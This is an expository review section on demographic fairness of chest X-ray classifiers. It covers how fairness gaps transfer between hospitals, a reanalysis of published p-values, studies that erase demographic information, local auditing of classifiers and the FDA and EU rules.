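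Clustering methods can suggest groups that are missing from the records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied one to a cardiomegaly classifier on the expanded CheXpert data. It produced 15 groups with accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92, a wider range than the 0.80 to 0.95 they found with recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera angle. Part of that difference arises because the method forms clusters partly from the classifier's own predictions. The worst cluster consists almost entirely of images classified as positive, so it was bound to contain many false positives. It was also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

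Another cluster on which the classifier performed poorly contained many pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues trained with group DRO, using membership in that cluster as the group, and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The procedure is still sensible to repeat on more images, because they chose every setting using only the cluster labels and kept the pacemaker annotations for the final test.

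## Does fairness achieved at one hospital hold at another?

Most hospitals that use a chest X-ray classifier will use one trained on other hospitals' patients. The scanners, the labels and the mix of patients may all differ, so a classifier with equal error rates for men and women at one hospital may have unequal rates at another.

Yang and colleagues tested this by running their MIMIC-CXR models, without further training, on five other collections: CheXpert, the NIH data, the pneumothorax collection SIIM, PadChest from Alicante in Spain, and VinDr from Hanoi in Vietnam. The collections differ a great deal. For example, pneumothorax appears on 3.4% of MIMIC-CXR images, 28.4% of SIIM images and 0.3% of PadChest images.

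For every combination of label and attribute, models with higher AUROC on the original data also tended to have higher AUROC on the external data. However, a model's AUROC can still fall on external data. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) cites a review of 83 radiology studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy.

Fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in error rates at home with their gaps on the external data for 16 combinations of label and attribute. Eight of the correlations were at least 0.5, three were positive but weaker, and five were negative. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so the models that were fairest at home were also fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and groups defined by both sex and race, so models with smaller gaps at home tended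 to have larger gaps elsewhere. The models with the best trade-offs between AUROC and fairness at home often no longer had the best trade-offs on the external data, for example for cardiomegaly and race.

The correlation of −0.50 is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.0044 implies about 30 data points, which would give a 95% interval from roughly −0.73 to −0.18 if the points were independent. The home test set also contains only about 90 images of Black women with pneumothorax, assuming the condition is as common among them as among Black patients in general. Noise in the measured gaps pulls correlations towards zero, so it could explain some of the weak ones, but it would not normally make a correlation negative.

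Merging the external collections, as Yang and colleagues did by default, also makes an age gap partly a gap between hospitals. The sizes and age distributions they list imply that the NIH data supply about 40% of the external images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients over 80. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) show how misleading merging can be in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. When they pooled patients from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of 117 models, but within either hospital it did not differ significantly in any of them. This problem does not affect Yang and colleagues' results for race, because CheXpert is their only external collection that records it.

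### How a small gap becomes a large one

Yang and colleagues split the external gap into parts. Write $e_g$ for the error rate of group $g$ at the original hospital and $e'_g$ for its error rate at the new one. Then for two groups $a$ and $b$

$$e'_a - e'_b = (e_a - e_b) + (e'_a - e_a) - (e'_b - e_b)$$

The first bracket on the right is the original gap. The other two are the changes that the move causes in each group. If both groups get worse by the same amount, the gap stays the same.

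Their example is a "No Finding" classifier that they trained on CheXpert and moved to MIMIC-CXR, the reverse of their usual direction. At Stanford, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points, so the classifier wrongly marked more ill women as healthy. Nearly all of the new gap comes from the unequal effect of the move. (The published home gap has a minus sign, with which the rounded figures add up to 3.0 rather than 3.2.)

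The formula is always true, so it can't explain why the move harmed women more. At a fixed threshold, a change in prevalence alone would leave each group's false-positive rate unchanged, so either the images or labels differed in some other way, or the threshold moved. Yang and colleagues refitted the threshold to each dataset. "No Finding" is four times as common in Boston as at Stanford, and a threshold refitted to data with a higher prevalence will usually be lower, which produces more false positives. Lowering a shared threshold can also affect one group more than another.

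The formula also shows how a negative correlation can arise. Suppose moving a model to another hospital always adds 4 points to women's error rate relative to men's. Three models with gaps of 0, −2 and −4 points at the home hospital (a minus sign means women have the lower error rate) will have gaps of 4, 2 and 0 at the new one, which reverses their fairness ranking.

Yang and colleagues found that moving a classifier to a new hospital affected patient groups unequally, and that this contributed significantly to the fairness gap there in every setting they examined. They conclude that reducing this unequal effect matters as much as reducing the gap at the original hospital. But a developer can't easily reduce the effect without knowing where the classifier will be used.

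### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer can still choose among finished models. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that need only data from the original hospital:

1. They kept the models whose overall validation AUROC was within 5% of the best ERM model's.
2. Each rule picked one model from these, such as the one with the smallest fairness gap at home.
3. They measured the chosen model's gap on one external collection and subtracted the smallest gap that any of the kept models reached there.
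4. They averaged this excess over 42 settings, each a combination of external collection, label and attribute.

Two selection rules led to smaller external gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest home gap. Both choose the model whose features reveal least about the patient's group, one using the accuracy of a linear probe and the other its AUROC. Yang and colleagues also compared the six training methods, taking from each the model with the smallest home gap. DANN, which trains the features against an adversary, had the smallest average external gap.

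The p-values for these comparisons are tiny, but they don't measure the size of the differences, which the paper plots but doesn't state in the text. The published values go down to $10^{-117}$, which is too small to come from 42 settings. The test compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, and with 42 numbers in each set the smallest p-value it can give is about $6 \times 10^{-25}$. It probably used the 1,000 bootstrap resamples that the paper describes.

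If so, it is possible to work backwards. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a random resample for the better rule has a smaller excess gap than a random resample for the other. With $n$ resamples for each, the test statistic is approximately

$$z = \left(\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{6n}$$

The last column of the table converts $\theta$ into a number of standard errors, assuming that the resampled averages follow independent normal distributions.

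| Comparison | Published p-value | $\theta$ | Difference in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest home gap | $9.6 \times 10^{-94}$ | 77% | 0.7 |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest home gap | $2.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 59% | 0.2 |
| DANN against ERM | $1.9 \times 10^{-117}$ | 80% | 0.8 |

A difference must be about 1.6 standard errors to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. The p-values are small because $z$ grows with the number of resamples, which a researcher can increase at will. With 10,000 resamples, the first p-value would have been below $10^{-900}$. A test that compared the rules setting by setting might be more decisive, since every rule was tested in the same 42 settings. The advantage of DANN and of low encoding is worth following up, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-values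 make it appear.

### Is group information the cause?

The selection rules are consistent with the strong correlation, at the training hospital, between how much "No Finding" models encode about age and how large their age gaps are. But how much a network has learned overall could affect both. A network trained briefly or under strong regularisation may learn less about everything, including age, and may therefore give young and old patients more similar scores. Yang and colleagues excluded models with an AUROC below 0.7, but the remaining models still vary widely in quality.

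Experiments that remove demographic information are better evidence. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared, shrank and warped their MIMIC-CXR training images. Their networks then encoded less demographic information, and differences in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. But such distortions also change much else about training, so the loss of demographic information may not have caused the improvement.

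Kim and colleagues removed information more selectively. They used a linear model to predict a network's features from one attribute, subtracted the prediction from the features, then refitted the final layer. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the features, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.026 and did not narrow the AUROC gaps between sexes or between age groups.

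Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, got a more encouraging result on CheXpert. They erased linearly encoded information about sex, race and age from the features of two pretrained networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. Patients under 40 had a higher "No Finding" false-positive rate than the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, but only from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. Test AUROC dropped by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. Erasure overcorrected BiomedCLIP's gap for patients over 80, whose rate went from 2.7 points below the largest age group's to 3.5 points above it.

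The two studies are compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured error rates at a shared threshold, which can change when AUROC does not. Age information therefore seems to cause part of the underdiagnosis gap in some networks. But both studies trained and tested on data from the same hospital, so neither shows that a network with less group information stays fair at another one. It is also hard to credit DANN's results at other hospitals to hiding group information, since Parikh and colleagues found that sex was almost as easy to recover after DANN as after ordinary training.

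### Other external tests

In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues also tested their 11 algorithms on external data, transferring models between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and between two sets of brain MRI scans from scanners with different magnetic field strengths. No algorithm significantly beat ERM on worst-group AUROC, the AUROC gap or overall AUROC, and some that had ranked above ERM on data from the training source ranked below it on external data. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of its training, again ranked first on worst-group and overall AUROC.

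This test could have detected only very large differences. Moving models in both directions for every shared attribute gives at most 10 combinations, so two algorithms' average ranks must differ by about 4.8 places in a ranking of 11 to count as different. The result also doesn't contradict DANN's lead in the other study, because that lead was in error rates, not AUROC.

Some methods outside the four families have done better. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added generated X-rays to the CheXpert training data and tested on the NIH data. In relative terms, average AUROC over five conditions rose by 5.2% and the AUROC gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. *FairGen* (2026), a later method also based on generated images, improved some fairness measures at the expense of others on three external collections,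 including MIMIC-CXR.

A gap can also persist across hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one network with fixed thresholds on CheXpert, the NIH data and PadChest, and patients under 40 had the lowest F1 score in all three. This may partly reflect the metric, since F1 tends to be lower where disease is rarer.

### What a hospital has to test for itself

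A fairness report from the developer's hospital is weak evidence of fairness at any other hospital. Before using a classifier, a hospital should run it on its own past X-rays, without showing the results to doctors, and count missed illnesses and false alarms in each group. Radiologists should label the test images, because automatic labels are too unreliable to measure small differences between groups.

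Such a test needs many patients. If the classifier misses about 20% of cases, measuring the gap in miss rates between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 500 ill patients from each group. That is feasible for a common finding, but identifying 500 Black patients with pneumothorax would take nearly 28,000 X-rays of Black patients if the condition is as common among them as in MIMIC-CXR.

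Statistical methods can further reduce the number of labelled images a fairness audit needs. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 500 labelled CheXpert images with 64,740 unlabelled ones to compare how often a classifier detected an enlarged heart in women and in men. The estimate was as precise as one from about 1,280 labelled images alone.

The hospital should also base its statistical tests on patients rather than images. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any racial difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent found a difference in false-positive rates 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Resampling whole patients, with all their images, brought this down to 5%.

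Hospitals also need to check the threshold on their own patients. Lotfinia and colleagues set each model's threshold to detect 80% of cases in pooled validation data from several hospitals. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical model detected only 70% of cases in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients. Among those without the finding, it raised false alarms for 28% of White patients and 13% of Hispanic patients. A lower threshold would catch more cases in both groups but would not make their detection rates equal. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured on external data apparently remained after they refitted the threshold to that data, so a single local threshold may not be enough.

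Setting a separate threshold for each group could bring their error rates closer together. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test any correction. They also cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, a method that doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

Simulation can predict some problems before a hospital has collected enough data for a local test. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered X-rays to look as though they came from another scanner or from a patient of the other sex, then measured how a classifier's performance changed. On PadChest, the simulation predicted the direction of the real change in every scanner test and in 83% of the demographic tests. Simulation covers only the changes that someone thought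 to simulate, so it doesn't replace a local test.

Testing has to continue once the classifier is in use. Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring patient outcomes and the classifier's performance in each group. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, patient populations drift over the years, and a model can become outdated as a result. Monitoring is slow for rare conditions because each group has few cases. A hospital that takes 30,000 X-rays a year, 5% of them of Black patients, would see about 27 cases of pneumothorax in that group each year, so it could measure the share of cases the classifier missed only to within about 15 percentage points. It would have to combine data from several years or several hospitals, and rely on more common findings for early warning. A new scanner, a change in which patients doctors refer or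 a software update is a reason to repeat the full test immediately.

### What regulators ask for

In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment. The agency moved towards asking for results by group in January 2025, when it published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which advises developers on what to submit for approval and has an appendix on validating performance. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the draft refers to sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, and to subgroup analysis as a check for bias. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds validation across representative populations and monitoring after sale.

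None of this is binding. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA put the final version on an agenda's B-list, which is for documents it will finish as resources allow. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

In August 2025, the FDA finalized guidance on plans for changing a device after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a developer with an approved plan can make the changes covered by the plan without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. A hospital's classifier may therefore change without a new review of its performance in each patient group.

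The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more explicit. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. Developers of these devices must examine the training data for bias and, where appropriate, state how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. Hospitals must monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions. These duties take effect in stages. In September 2025, BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gave 2026 and 2027 as the expected dates for health AI, but the European Commission proposed a delay two months later. Neither the Act nor the FDA draft sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups, so each hospital still has to set its own.
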